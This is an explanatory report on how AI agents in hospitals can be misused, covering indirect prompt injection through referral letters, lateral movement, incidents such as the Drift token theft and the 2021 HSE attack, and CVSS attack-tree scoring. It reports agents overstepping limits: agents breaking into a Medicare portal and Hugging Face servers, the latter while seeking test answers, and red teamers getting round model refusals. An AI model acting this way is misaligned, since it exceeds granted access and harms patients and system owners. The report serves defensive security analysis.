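A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

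Every permission check in this story worked as designed. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the folder, but it had no way to check whether the person who chose the file name was also allowed to.

An attacker who has no access to the EHR can use the agent's access by planting instructions in a referral letter. If the planted text makes the agent request another patient's record, the EHR accepts the agent's token, which is valid and has a suitable scope, and returns the data. A stricter password policy would not help, because the agent has authenticated correctly.

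The classic remedy is to make the program act with the authority of whoever made the request. A receptionist who messages an agent connected to the pharmacy could then get only what the receptionist's own account allows. This works well for messages from known users, and it would remove much of the danger of a shared ward agent.

It works less well for indirect prompt injection. If a clerk asks the agent to summarize a letter containing planted instructions, those instructions take effect under the clerk's authority. The EHR can't distinguish tool calls prompted by the clerk's request from those prompted by the letter, and the program around the model usually can't either. A hospital could have that program withdraw permissions once the agent has read outside material, so that after opening a letter the agent can look up only the patient named in the task. But someone has to decide which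 permissions to withdraw for each kind of task, and some letters legitimately concern more than one patient, such as a mother and her newborn.

### An illustrative access graph

An access graph shows each system as a point, with an arrow from one point to another if someone who controls the first system has a credential or permission that works on the second. Counting the points within a certain number of arrows of a starting point gives a rough measure of how far an intruder can get from there.

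In a hypothetical hospital, an agent holds credentials for the EHR, the imaging archive, the interface engine and staff messaging. It can reach the laboratory, pharmacy and billing systems through the interface engine. It can also use staff messaging to reach two other agents, which accept requests from colleagues' accounts.

| Steps from the agent | Reached through | What the intruder reaches | Number |
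|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's own credentials | EHR, imaging archive, interface engine, staff messaging | 4 |
| 2 | Interface engine | Laboratory, pharmacy, billing | 3 |
| 2 | Staff messaging | Two further agents | 2 |

The intruder reaches four systems directly and nine within two steps, counting each further agent as a system.

Suppose the hospital removes the agent's credential for the interface engine and blocks its messages to other agents. The first change cuts off its access to the engine and the three systems behind it, and the second cuts off its access to the two other agents. It can still reach the EHR, the imaging archive and staff messaging. The agent may lose little useful function, since laboratory results arrive in the EHR anyway and it can still message staff.

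The count can mislead because it gives every system equal weight. Removing the EHR credential would lower the total only from nine to eight, although the EHR probably holds the most sensitive data. Bettelheim reports that an agent with broad access to records, billing and communications could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders. The harm from these outcomes varies greatly, which the count doesn't reflect.

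The diagram also omits the limits on each credential. Read-only access to the imaging archive lets an intruder steal scans but not delete them. An interface-engine account might only show whether messages are moving, in which case the arrows to the laboratory, pharmacy and billing should be removed. A more accurate version would label each arrow with the permitted actions and the patients covered.

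An arrow to another agent is less certain than a credential, because the second agent may refuse the request. But in the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash shared a link to a poisoned document with other agents without being asked. Wang, Ba and colleagues warn that a weakness in one OpenClaw agent may spread to other agents and services. If one of the two other agents complies, its credentials add a third step, and the total may rise above nine.

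### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 an attacker took data from many companies using OAuth tokens held by Drift, a chat agent that answers visitors on company websites. Drift held the tokens because its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, and downloaded material from several of its code collections. The attacker then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens for customers' connections.

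*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for further credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. The theft did not rely on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

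On 9 August the attacker used the stolen Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The theft stayed small because the tokens gave only narrow access. Larsen and colleagues explain that the attacker could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same company.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed account of its losses. On 12 August the attacker signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the Salesloft connection's credential and listed the types of data stored there. Over the next two days the attacker counted accounts, contacts and users, and studied how support staff handled cases. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job.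 Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

Salesloft revoked the Drift connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn it was affected until 23 August, six days after the attacker took the data. A hospital that relies on a vendor's agent could face a similar delay, since the vendor may discover the theft first.

Customers had pasted credentials into the free text of some support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. Hospital staff may likewise put passwords in messages or helpdesk tickets. If they do, an agent with read-only access to messages can give an intruder a way into systems where the agent has no account.

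Cloudflare wanted Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the connection's credential could also export support cases in bulk. The attacker didn't manipulate the chat agent's model, and Drift was not an edge-side agent, so the case mainly shows how much access a token can give. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each connected application only the access it needs and to restrict the network addresses from which it can sign in.

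Restricting logins to approved IP addresses might well have stopped the logins that Cloudflare recorded. Salesloft states that genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and it lists the addresses used against Cloudflare as malicious. The same restriction would do little against an intruder who steers an edge-side agent, because the agent's requests come from an approved address.

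### Access that outlasts its purpose

In 2024, Otter's meeting agent recorded doctors at an Ontario hospital without any attacker being involved. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2025) traces the incident to access that the hospital had failed to withdraw.

When a physician left a hospital in June 2023, the organiser of a recurring meeting didn't take him off the invitation. He had used his personal email address for it, against hospital policy, so the meeting stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024 he installed Otter, an AI transcription agent, on his own device, and it found the meeting link through his calendar. On 23 September it joined the meeting, the hospital's online hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease, and recorded it without notice.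 The physician himself had not attended the rounds since he left, as Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The summary and transcript Otter sent out included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

The hospital had a reason to invite one of its doctors to a meeting, and the doctor had a reason to let a note-taker use his calendar. Together, these grants of access gave the note-taker information about seven patients, which nobody had decided to share with it.

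The hospital found the disclosure hard to undo. It asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The Commissioner's office recommended that the hospital ask Otter directly.

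Afterwards, the hospital set its firewall to block tools such as Otter on site. This would probably not have prevented the incident, since the former physician was using his own device and no longer worked there. Two of the office's recommendations to the hospital address the cause more directly. One is to check that departing staff immediately lose all access, including calendar invitations. The other is to make the host of any online meeting about patients admit each participant from a virtual lobby.

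Edge-side agents give a hospital more permissions to keep track of. If a doctor approves an agent's access to the EHR and later leaves, disabling the doctor's password may not cancel the agent's refresh token. A service account created for a three-month pilot can also keep working after the pilot ends. An intruder who finds either one gains access that perhaps nobody is monitoring, because no current staff member needs it.

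### What changes when text can steer the program

A reader could reasonably object that any integrated software carries the risks described here. Hospitals connected their systems long before they had agents, and an interface engine may hold credentials for a dozen clinical systems. Anyone who takes over that engine can do great damage.

Much of the objection is correct. The Drift attacker could have stolen equally powerful tokens from a vendor of ordinary web forms, and the Ontario tool needed only a calendar entry. The basic remedies are the same for an agent as for an interface engine. Each account should have narrow permissions, credentials should expire, and somebody should revoke them when a person leaves or a project ends.

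An agent differs from an interface engine mainly in who can choose its requests. Programmers and administrators decide in advance what an interface engine sends. If its account also has permission to delete pharmacy orders, an outsider can't use that permission without stealing the credential, exploiting a flaw or changing the configuration. An agent chooses its requests based on the text it reads, so anyone who can get it to read a letter can try to make it use any permission it has, including those its normal work never requires. Excess permissions are therefore more dangerous on an agent, and a hospital should assess an agent by everything its credentials allow rather than by its assigned tasks.

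An agent can also combine permissions in ways that nobody planned. An agent with access to both patient records and email can send a patient's record to a stranger, even though each permission may look acceptable on an approval form. With ordinary software, someone would first have to connect the two systems.

Agents may also persist when a system refuses a request, whereas a conventional program would normally report an error or repeat the same request. Brinsa describes a case outside hospitals, in which an OpenAI research agent was studying public spending on medicines in Australia in June 2026. When a government statistics portal kept refusing its requests, the agent found another way in and retrieved non-public files, although nobody had told it to break in. According to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the agent also saved records on an internal server, but officials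 reported no sign that it had taken personal data.

Ordinary software can be worse in one respect, because a flaw in an interface engine may work every time an attacker uses it, whereas a model often ignores or refuses planted instructions. A hospital can also limit what an agent decides. If a fixed program fetches one patient's letter, has the model summarise it and files the summary in that patient's record, planted text can make the summary false but can't redirect the program to another patient or system. This brings the risk closer to that of the hospital's older software, but gives up the flexibility that makes an agent useful across several systems.

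## Reaching other machines from the agent's computer

Suppose a hospital gives an agent a single account that can only read radiology reports. An intruder who hijacks the agent gets little from that account. But the agent runs on a radiology workstation that can connect to other machines on the hospital's network. System-level access lets the intruder use the workstation to find those machines and break into them.

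Since long before agents existed, intruders have taken over one ordinary computer, often a clerk's, and moved from there towards machines that hold more data or control more of the organisation. An agent's computer is a useful starting point because the agent can already run commands there. Once the agent has run a program the intruder chose, the intruder can continue by hand through that program and may no longer need the model.

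### From one computer to the next

An intruder on an unfamiliar network must first find out what is on it, a stage called discovery. An agent with system-level access can contact addresses in turn and record which machines answer and what services they offer. It can also find machines by reading files on its own computer. On a radiology workstation, for example, the image viewer's settings identify the imaging archive, and the list of shared folders identifies file servers.

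Most large hospitals also run a directory, usually Microsoft's Active Directory. This is a central database of the users, computers and permissions in a domain, the group of machines that an organisation manages together. By default, any signed-in user can look up much of the directory, so an intruder with an ordinary staff account can often get a list of servers and administrators without probing the network. Wang and colleagues found in their benchmark that agents do this kind of work readily.

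The intruder then needs credentials that work on other machines. The host may hold other people's credentials as well as the agent's own. Browsers save passwords, and staff leave passwords in scripts and notes. Windows also keeps some sign-in data in memory so that users don't have to retype a password for every shared folder. If an IT technician is signed in to the workstation, that data may include an administrator's credential. Reading another user's sign-in data normally requires administrator rights on the host, so what the intruder can collect depends partly on which account the agent runs under.

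A computer often stores a password as a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can directly turn back into the password. An intruder who copies the hash can scramble millions of guesses on another machine until one matches, which happens quickly if the password is short.

The intruder can enter the next machine by signing in with a stolen credential through the remote-access features that administrators use, or by exploiting a flaw in one of the machine's services. The host's position inside the network matters most, because a hospital's outer firewall blocks most connections from the internet but usually doesn't control those between internal machines, such as a radiology workstation and a nearby server. An agent that could only call one application's functions could not make such a connection.

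Finally, the intruder usually needs higher privileges. A program starts with the permissions of the account that runs it, and an ordinary staff account can't read other users' data or switch off security software. An administrator of one machine can do both there, and a domain administrator can do both on nearly every Windows computer in the hospital.

On some hosts, the agent already has the rights it needs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026 and found that the agent typically runs with the host user's privileges. If that user can act as administrator without retyping a password, a hijacked session can change users' passwords and take lasting control of the host. OpenClaw can also modify its own code and settings, so a planted instruction could in theory make it disable its security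 features. The IBM researchers regard this as a consequence of letting an agent act as the user, not as a bug that a patch could remove.

Intruders usually repeat these stages from each new machine they get into, because it may hold credentials that the last one lacked or connect to a part of the network that the last one couldn't reach.

### Why hospital networks are easy to cross

A hospital may keep an MRI scanner for fifteen years or more because it is expensive and still produces good images. The computer that controls the scanner often runs an ordinary operating system, which becomes outdated sooner. Microsoft released Windows 7 in 2009 and ended free security updates for it in January 2020. A scanner bought with Windows 7 in 2012 and kept for fifteen years would still be in use in 2027, seven years after those updates ended.

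The hospital's own technicians often can't fix this. The manufacturer tests and supports the scanner with a particular set of software, and an update it hasn't approved could disrupt the scanner or end the support contract. The same goes for security software, which might slow the scanner at a bad moment. The scanner is then left with known flaws and no software to report an intruder.

Old clinical software can also keep the ordinary computers around it on outdated operating systems. In 2021 the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, still had many machines on Windows 7, which Microsoft no longer fully supported. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned after a ransomware attack, recommended upgrading the national medical imaging system, which was keeping a large number of computers on Windows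 7, so that the HSE could move to Windows 10. Microsoft ended standard support for the ordinary editions of Windows 10 in October 2025.

Clinical systems also tend to accept each other's connections with few checks. The designers of the older standards assumed that anything on the hospital's network belonged there. An imaging archive commonly recognises a scanner or viewing station by its network address and a short name the device sends, with no password. An intruder on a radiology workstation that the archive already recognises may therefore be able to request images without stealing any credential. Older HL7 connections often have neither a login nor encryption.

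The layout of the network determines how many such systems an intruder can try. Ireland's National Healthcare Network connected hospitals and community services across the country. The HSE alone had about 4,000 locations, 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and similar devices. PwC describes the network as mostly "flat", meaning it lacked segmentation, the division into zones with controlled traffic between them. This layout let staff easily reach the applications they needed, but it also let an intruder in one organisation reach the others.

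Links between directories can widen access further. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), from Ireland's state auditor, explains that a trust between two domains lets authenticated users in one use systems in the other. Many Irish hospitals are voluntary hospitals, which are legally separate from the HSE, so an intruder can use such a trust to move from one employer's computers to another's. According to PwC, system administrators' permissions were also complex and nobody had mapped them, so the HSE could not easily have worked out which systems a given administrator's account would open.

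Manufacturers of scanners and laboratory analysers often maintain them remotely, through a connection that may stay open all year and an account that several engineers share. An intruder already inside the network can try to sign in to the maintenance software. If the manufacturer uses the same password at every site, a password stolen from one hospital also works at the others. The hospital may also be unable to change the password without the manufacturer's help.

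The HSE had very few people to monitor its network. PwC counted about 15 full-time equivalent staff in cybersecurity roles, two of them students, or roughly one for every 4,700 devices. The HSE had no security monitoring that could effectively detect and investigate alerts across its systems, and it did not install updates effectively.

These figures are from one health service in 2021. An intruder could reach far fewer machines in a hospital with a newer, segmented network, and Ireland's network may have improved since the review. But hospital equipment stays in use for a long time, so improvements arrive slowly. A scanner bought in 2021 could still be in use in the mid-2030s.

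### The 2021 attack on Ireland's health service

The attack on the HSE began on one staff computer and did not involve an AI agent. On 16 March 2021 the attackers emailed a malicious Excel file to an HSE employee, who opened the file two days later. The dates below come from PwC, except 25 and 31 March, which come from The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, an account of the same review. The name of the hospital mentioned for 12 May comes from the Comptroller and Auditor General.

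| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 March | The employee opened the file, and malware infected the workstation. |
| 25 March | The attackers set up access that would survive a restart of the workstation. |
| 31 March | Antivirus software on the workstation detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. |
| 7 May | The attackers entered the HSE's servers for the first time. |
| 8–12 May | They entered seven hospitals, six of them voluntary. |
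| 10 May | One hospital found malicious activity on a domain controller, a server that runs the directory. |
| 12 May | Beaumont Hospital alerted the HSE to malicious activity. |
| 13 May | The HSE's antivirus provider emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. |
| 14 May, 1 a.m. | The attackers ran the Conti ransomware, which encrypted files across the HSE. |

The attackers took 50 days to get from the first workstation to the first HSE server. They then entered seven hospitals within five days and encrypted the HSE's files two days later. They may have been inactive for some of the 50 days, because criminal groups often infect many organisations and return later to the promising ones. Either way, the defenders had those 50 days to respond while the intrusion was still small.

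They missed the early warning because the antivirus software was in monitor mode and nobody followed up its detections. The software on the first workstation had also gone more than a year without new signatures, the descriptions it uses to recognise malware. Near the end, however, on 13 May, one hospital and Ireland's Department of Health prevented attacks on their own networks.

PwC found that the attackers used well-known techniques and software, took over many highly privileged accounts and copied data before encrypting it. The attack didn't require unusual skill. PwC worked from documents and interviews and did not independently verify everything it received, but the main dates come from a forensic investigation by the HSE's incident response company.

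The damage could also have been worse. PwC notes that the attackers did not target medical devices and that the ransomware could not spread by itself from one domain to another. The attackers also released a decryption key on 20 May, but the HSE still took more than four months to recover.

An intruder who hijacks an edge-side agent starts with much of what the attackers in Ireland had by 25 March. The agent runs on an internal computer, carries out commands, takes messages from outside and often restarts with the machine. Antivirus software would be less likely to flag it, since staff installed it on purpose. The intruder would still have to find the servers and gain access to privileged accounts, which the attackers in Ireland did with ordinary tools.

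### OpenClaw on a company's internal network

An experiment at the security company Sophos gives some idea of how much an agent speeds up that work. McKerchar's *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found* describes how the company's red team, staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, gave OpenClaw a standard set of their tools and put it on one of Sophos's older networks.

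The network was in real use, but most of the company's critical systems run in isolated cloud environments. The red team had not tested this network for a while and chose it partly to give the agent a decent chance of finding something. The result is therefore a poor guide to well-kept networks, but it is more relevant to hospitals, where old and rarely tested networks are common.

The team spent most of its time on restrictions. It strictly controlled traffic into and out of the network, so that an outsider would struggle to send the agent instructions or receive data from it. It considered public skills generally low in quality, so it used none and turned its own written testing procedures into skills instead. It also added a step at which a person had to approve the agent's actions. McKerchar also worried that an agent told only to make the network secure might try to do so by taking control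 of the domain, encrypting everything and discarding the key.

The agent stayed within its limits and produced 23 findings that the team considered useful. One stage of the work, mapping the directory, took three hours instead of three days. When a promising route was blocked, the agent suggested renting a cloud computer with a graphics processor to guess the password behind a hash it had obtained, and it did so after a person agreed.

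McKerchar reports no human comparison on the same network, so the three days are presumably the team's usual time for such a task. Sophos also sells security products, and this was a single test. Still, a large time saving at this stage is plausible, because mapping a directory is mostly methodical lookup and cross-referencing. The test provides much less evidence about whether an agent could get through a whole hospital on its own, since people had written its procedures and approved its steps.

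The models regularly refused the work because it looked malicious. The team got around most of the refusals, though this took some time. An intruder using a hospital's agent would face the same refusals, but could avoid them by running conventional tools from the host or by connecting a different model.

The team also made no attempt at stealth, and the agent set off many alerts in Sophos's monitoring systems. McKerchar expects that a stealthy version would have needed a different design and met many more refusals. A hospital that watches its alerts would have had a fair chance of noticing an agent like this one, but the HSE might not have in 2021, when nobody was following up the alerts from its antivirus software.

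### What testers found on agents' hosts

Sophos's agent worked on a network that its owners had carefully fenced off. Commercial agent products often run with fewer precautions. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on two proprietary agent products. Researchers had mostly studied open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether the stricter development process behind proprietary products made them safer. Neither was a hospital system, and both ran in cloud containers, which are meant to separate a program from the rest of its host.

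The first product was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. The testers found that someone with permission only to file a bug report could hide instructions in it that developers would not see on the page. When a developer marked the report for the assistant to handle, the assistant followed the instructions and ran commands on its host machine. The product's developers had limited it to approved commands, but the attack got around this limit because some of those commands can start other programs.

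From the container, the testers opened a connection to a server outside the company. They could also reach internal cloud storage with copies of other repositories that the assistant served, so a bug report about one project had given them access to the code of others. The testers had the product's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, which sped up their work, but they believe a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside.

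The second product let customers design their own agents and give them tools that run code. When the testers asked for a program that would give them remote control of the container, the model warned that the program might be unsafe but then wrote and ran it. Another feature ran customers' code without using a model.

This container had no limits on outbound connections. It also held material that would help an intruder continue an attack, including security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files stayed in its storage between sessions, so one customer might have found another's files.

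The testers did not use these leftovers to take over further machines, but they describe them as things that could help an intruder do so. The tests are therefore evidence about only the early stages of lateral movement. Containers like these exist to run one product. A hospital workstation would probably offer an intruder more, because it may have accumulated years of saved passwords, shared folders and connections to clinical systems.

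These weaknesses arose partly because the development team assumed that the company's existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications without trouble, would also be safe for an agent. Unlike an agent, those applications could not write and run new code. The existing monitoring did not flag the testers' activity because the activity came from a trusted internal service. A hospital could easily make the same assumption as the development team and install an agent on a workstation because the workstation has always been safe.

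### Break-ins with no attacker

In 2026 AI agents also entered other organisations' systems with no attacker directing them. These were test agents with fewer safeguards than public products, not hospital deployments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests looked for the answers on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They first ran commands on its servers on 11 July and had spread to several groups of servers by the next day. They ran code on dozens of servers (41, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), gained full control of one server, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.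 No person chose their route through either company's systems, though a hospital may take longer to cross than a cloud service made up of many similar servers.

The Australian intrusion of June 2026, by an agent researching public spending on medicines, went less far. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises. One of the sites was a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's notice to Services Australia. According to the notice, the model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, all without an account. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient-level records, personal information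 or credentials, or had set up lasting access. By this account, the agent entered only one server, but it had started outside the network and could reach only a public website. An agent on a hospital workstation that is denied access to one machine can try others on the internal network. OpenAI had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August, but Services Australia's staff first saw the notice on 11 September, twelve weeks after the agent got in.

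## Scoring the attack paths

A hospital that traces every route through an agent's accounts and host will find more routes than it can close at once. The access-graph count shows how many systems an intruder could reach, but not how hard each step would be. Attack-defence trees are meant to score that difficulty.

An attack tree splits an attacker's goal into the ways of achieving it, and those into steps. An attack-defence tree also shows which defences would make each step harder. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws attack trees for an LLM health care assistant and rates the risks by judgement. Their follow-up study adds defences and scores the steps with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

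### The assistant and its attack trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* describes the assistant, which exists only as a design. It has a web application where patients and clinicians type questions, a platform that holds patient records, links to outside services such as translators, and an LLM that runs on the organisation's own infrastructure. An LLM agent acts as the orchestrator, planning the tasks and calling the other parts.

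The trees cover three goals:

- Interfering with medical procedures, for example by making the assistant recommend the wrong drug. The tree has five branches: prompt injection, poor separation of users' sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic.
- Leaking patient records, through a user's session, through the LLM's stored session data, or by extracting data that the model memorised in training.
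- Disrupting access to records. This tree has seven branches, including floods of prompts and endless loops between tools.

Most branches have two stages: preconditions, which give the attacker a position to attack from, and an execution step, which is the attack itself. For prompt injection, the attacker can meet the preconditions by stealing a user's login, infecting a user's computer, being a malicious member of staff, stealing an access key, or intercepting web traffic. The attacker then injects instructions, either directly or through material the assistant reads.

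Each step gets an exploitability score, and a higher score means an easier attack. Three rules combine the scores:

- If the attacker can choose between alternatives, the highest score counts, because the attacker will take the easiest one.
- If the attacker needs several things together, the lowest score counts, because the hardest one decides whether the attack succeeds.
- A whole path gets the lower of its precondition score and its execution score.

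The path rule needs steps that happen in order, which ordinary attack trees don't represent. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) formally defined ordered steps and showed how to calculate their scores from the bottom of the tree up.

A further rule adjusts the complexity rating of the execution step to reflect how the attacker got in. The step counts as low complexity if most of the possible preconditions have low complexity, and as high complexity otherwise, including when there is a tie.

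### The CVSS formula

FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, defines exploitability in version 3.1 as

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors have fixed values:

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV (attack vector) | How close the attacker must be to the target | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| AC (attack complexity) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
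| PR (privileges required) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI (user interaction) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

Suppose an attacker with an ordinary user account can carry out a low-complexity attack over the network without any action by another user. The score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. If a defence raises the complexity to high, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and the score falls to 1.62. The highest possible score is 3.89, for a low-complexity network attack that needs no account and no user action.

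To score a step, the researchers find a similar published vulnerability in other software and reuse its values. If several fit, they use the most exploitable one. They did not attack the assistant to obtain the scores, so their accuracy depends on how closely the vulnerabilities resemble the steps.

The scoring includes the severity of the outcome only at the goal, because a step such as stealing a session can serve several goals, and adding severity at every step would count the same harm more than once. Each goal gets a high impact on one property: integrity for interference, confidentiality for leaks and availability for disruption. A high impact on one property has the value 0.56, which the formula multiplies by 6.42 to give 3.60. The base score, from 0 to 10, is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place.

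### The dominant paths

In the prompt injection branch, the easiest precondition is infecting a user's computer, which scores 3.89. A stolen login and a malicious staff member each score 2.84, interception scores 2.22, and a stolen access key scores 2.07. The preconditions as a group take the highest of these scores, 3.89. The execution step also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Its base score is 7.5, which CVSS classes as High.

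Thirteen of the fifteen branches in the three attack trees have a base score of 7.5. The exceptions are interception of web traffic in the first tree (5.9) and prompt flooding in the third (6.5).

The researchers attribute this to their assumptions. They chose low-complexity attacks that work over a network without an account or a user's help, and they gave each goal one high impact. These choices put exploitability at its maximum, so the scores can't be used to tell the thirteen branches apart. According to the researchers, equal scores don't mean equal risks, and the tree still shows where each risk lies. The risk of prompt injection lies mainly in users' computers and weak guardrails on the model, while the risk of orchestration errors lies in missing checks on the orchestrator's tasks and memory.

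The earlier ratings, which were based on judgement, did separate the risks. Nagaraja and Bahsi rated each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorised procedures 12 and mixing up patients' information 9. They rated the likelihood of prompt injection at 4 and that of orchestrator errors at only 2 to 3, because an attacker on the orchestrator needs to know how the hospital's care tasks fit together.

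CVSS can't reproduce that difference because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses. This assumption is partly reasonable. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, notes the argument that attackers can now get much of the knowledge they need from LLMs and existing exploits. But knowledge of one hospital's workflows is harder to get than knowledge of a common software flaw. The ratings by judgement also have a weakness, because the two researchers had not yet checked them with clinicians and security practitioners.

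Scores also cluster outside these trees. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on LLMs with CVSS and three other established methods and found that scores varied little between types of attack. A hospital that ranked its LLM risks by base score would probably find many of them tied.

### Four defence strategies compared

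The method is more informative about defences. The researchers treated each control as a change to one or more of the four factors, then recalculated the prompt injection path under four strategies. They also ranked the cost of each control from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

| Strategy | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defences | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
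| Harden one major precondition (infected computers) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting only users' computers reduces the score little, because the attacker can still steal a login or recruit a staff member. Guardrails on the model reduce it further and may cost less. Hardening all the preconditions reduces it most. Adding human approval then does not reduce it further, because the path score is already at the level of the preconditions. The researchers still consider approval useful as a last resort before a high-impact clinical action.

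The result was slightly different for orchestration errors. Hardening execution alone lowered that path's score to 1.62, as low as any other strategy did, so the best place to spend money depends on the path.

These reductions follow from the researchers' judgements about what each control does. If they judge that a control raises complexity from low to high, the step's score falls by 43%, whether the control would stop one attack in ten or nine in ten. The formula has no value between low and high for a partial defence, such as a filter that attackers can defeat by rewording.

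The trees also leave out an attack that matters to hospitals, in which someone hides instructions in a referral letter. In the trees, an attacker must take over a user's account, computer or connection before injecting a prompt, but this attack requires none of those. Stronger logins and better-protected computers would not make it harder, so a hospital whose agent reads outside letters should not expect the 1.62 in the table from hardening those five preconditions.

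### Lateral movement and the Scope setting

The Scope metric in CVSS records whether an attack on one component can harm others under separate access control. If it can't, Scope is Unchanged. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of a flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker read files on the host computer. Scope is Changed in this case because the virtual machine and the host have separate access controls.

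The follow-up study sets Scope to Unchanged throughout and excludes lateral movement into external systems. The researchers reason that all three goals lie within the assistant's own security domain and that a fixed setting keeps the calculations transparent and comparable. This is reasonable for a study of one assistant, but it omits most of the danger of a hijacked agent with system-level access.

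The low-complexity attack that scored 2.84 shows the difference. If its only impact is a high loss of confidentiality, its base score with Scope Unchanged is 2.84 + 3.60, which rounds up to 6.5. With Scope Changed, the formula differs in three places:

1. The value for low privileges rises from 0.62 to 0.68, which raises exploitability to 3.11.
2. A different impact formula gives 3.99 instead of 3.60.
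3. The sum is multiplied by 1.08, which gives 7.67 and rounds up to 7.7.

The attack's rating rises from Medium to High, though the attacker starts the same way. A hospital that fixes High flaws first would deal with this attack sooner.

Even the higher score gives little indication of how far an intruder can get. Scope has only two values, so an agent that opens one further system and an agent that opens twelve can both score 7.7. The access-graph count is a better measure of this reach. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* explains that CVSS 4.0 drops Scope and has analysts rate the impact on the vulnerable system and on subsequent systems separately. The researchers kept version 3.1 because most of the vulnerabilities they compared against had official scores only in that version, and they describe moving to 4.0 as a natural next step.

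### When closing one route lowers the score too far

The majority rule can make a path look safer than it is. The researchers' example has two alternative ways in, both of low complexity, followed by an execution step that scores 2.84. The hospital then hardens one of the two, leaving one low-complexity route and one high-complexity route. Because this is a tie, the execution step counts as high complexity and its score falls to 1.62. The path score falls too, even though the attacker can still use the other route as before.

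The researchers' reason is that a foothold that is harder to get usually leaves the attacker worse placed for the next step. An attacker who depends on rare timing, for instance, may have trouble repeating the attack. This is plausible for an attacker who takes the hardened route, but it doesn't apply to one who takes the open route, and the method's own rule for alternatives is based on attackers choosing the easiest. The researchers also call their treatment of ties conservative, but a tie lowers the estimated risk, which is less cautious for a defender.

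More oddly, the same rule can lower a path's score because the attacker has gained an option. If a path has one easy way in and an analyst discovers a second, difficult one, the result is again a tie, and the score falls.

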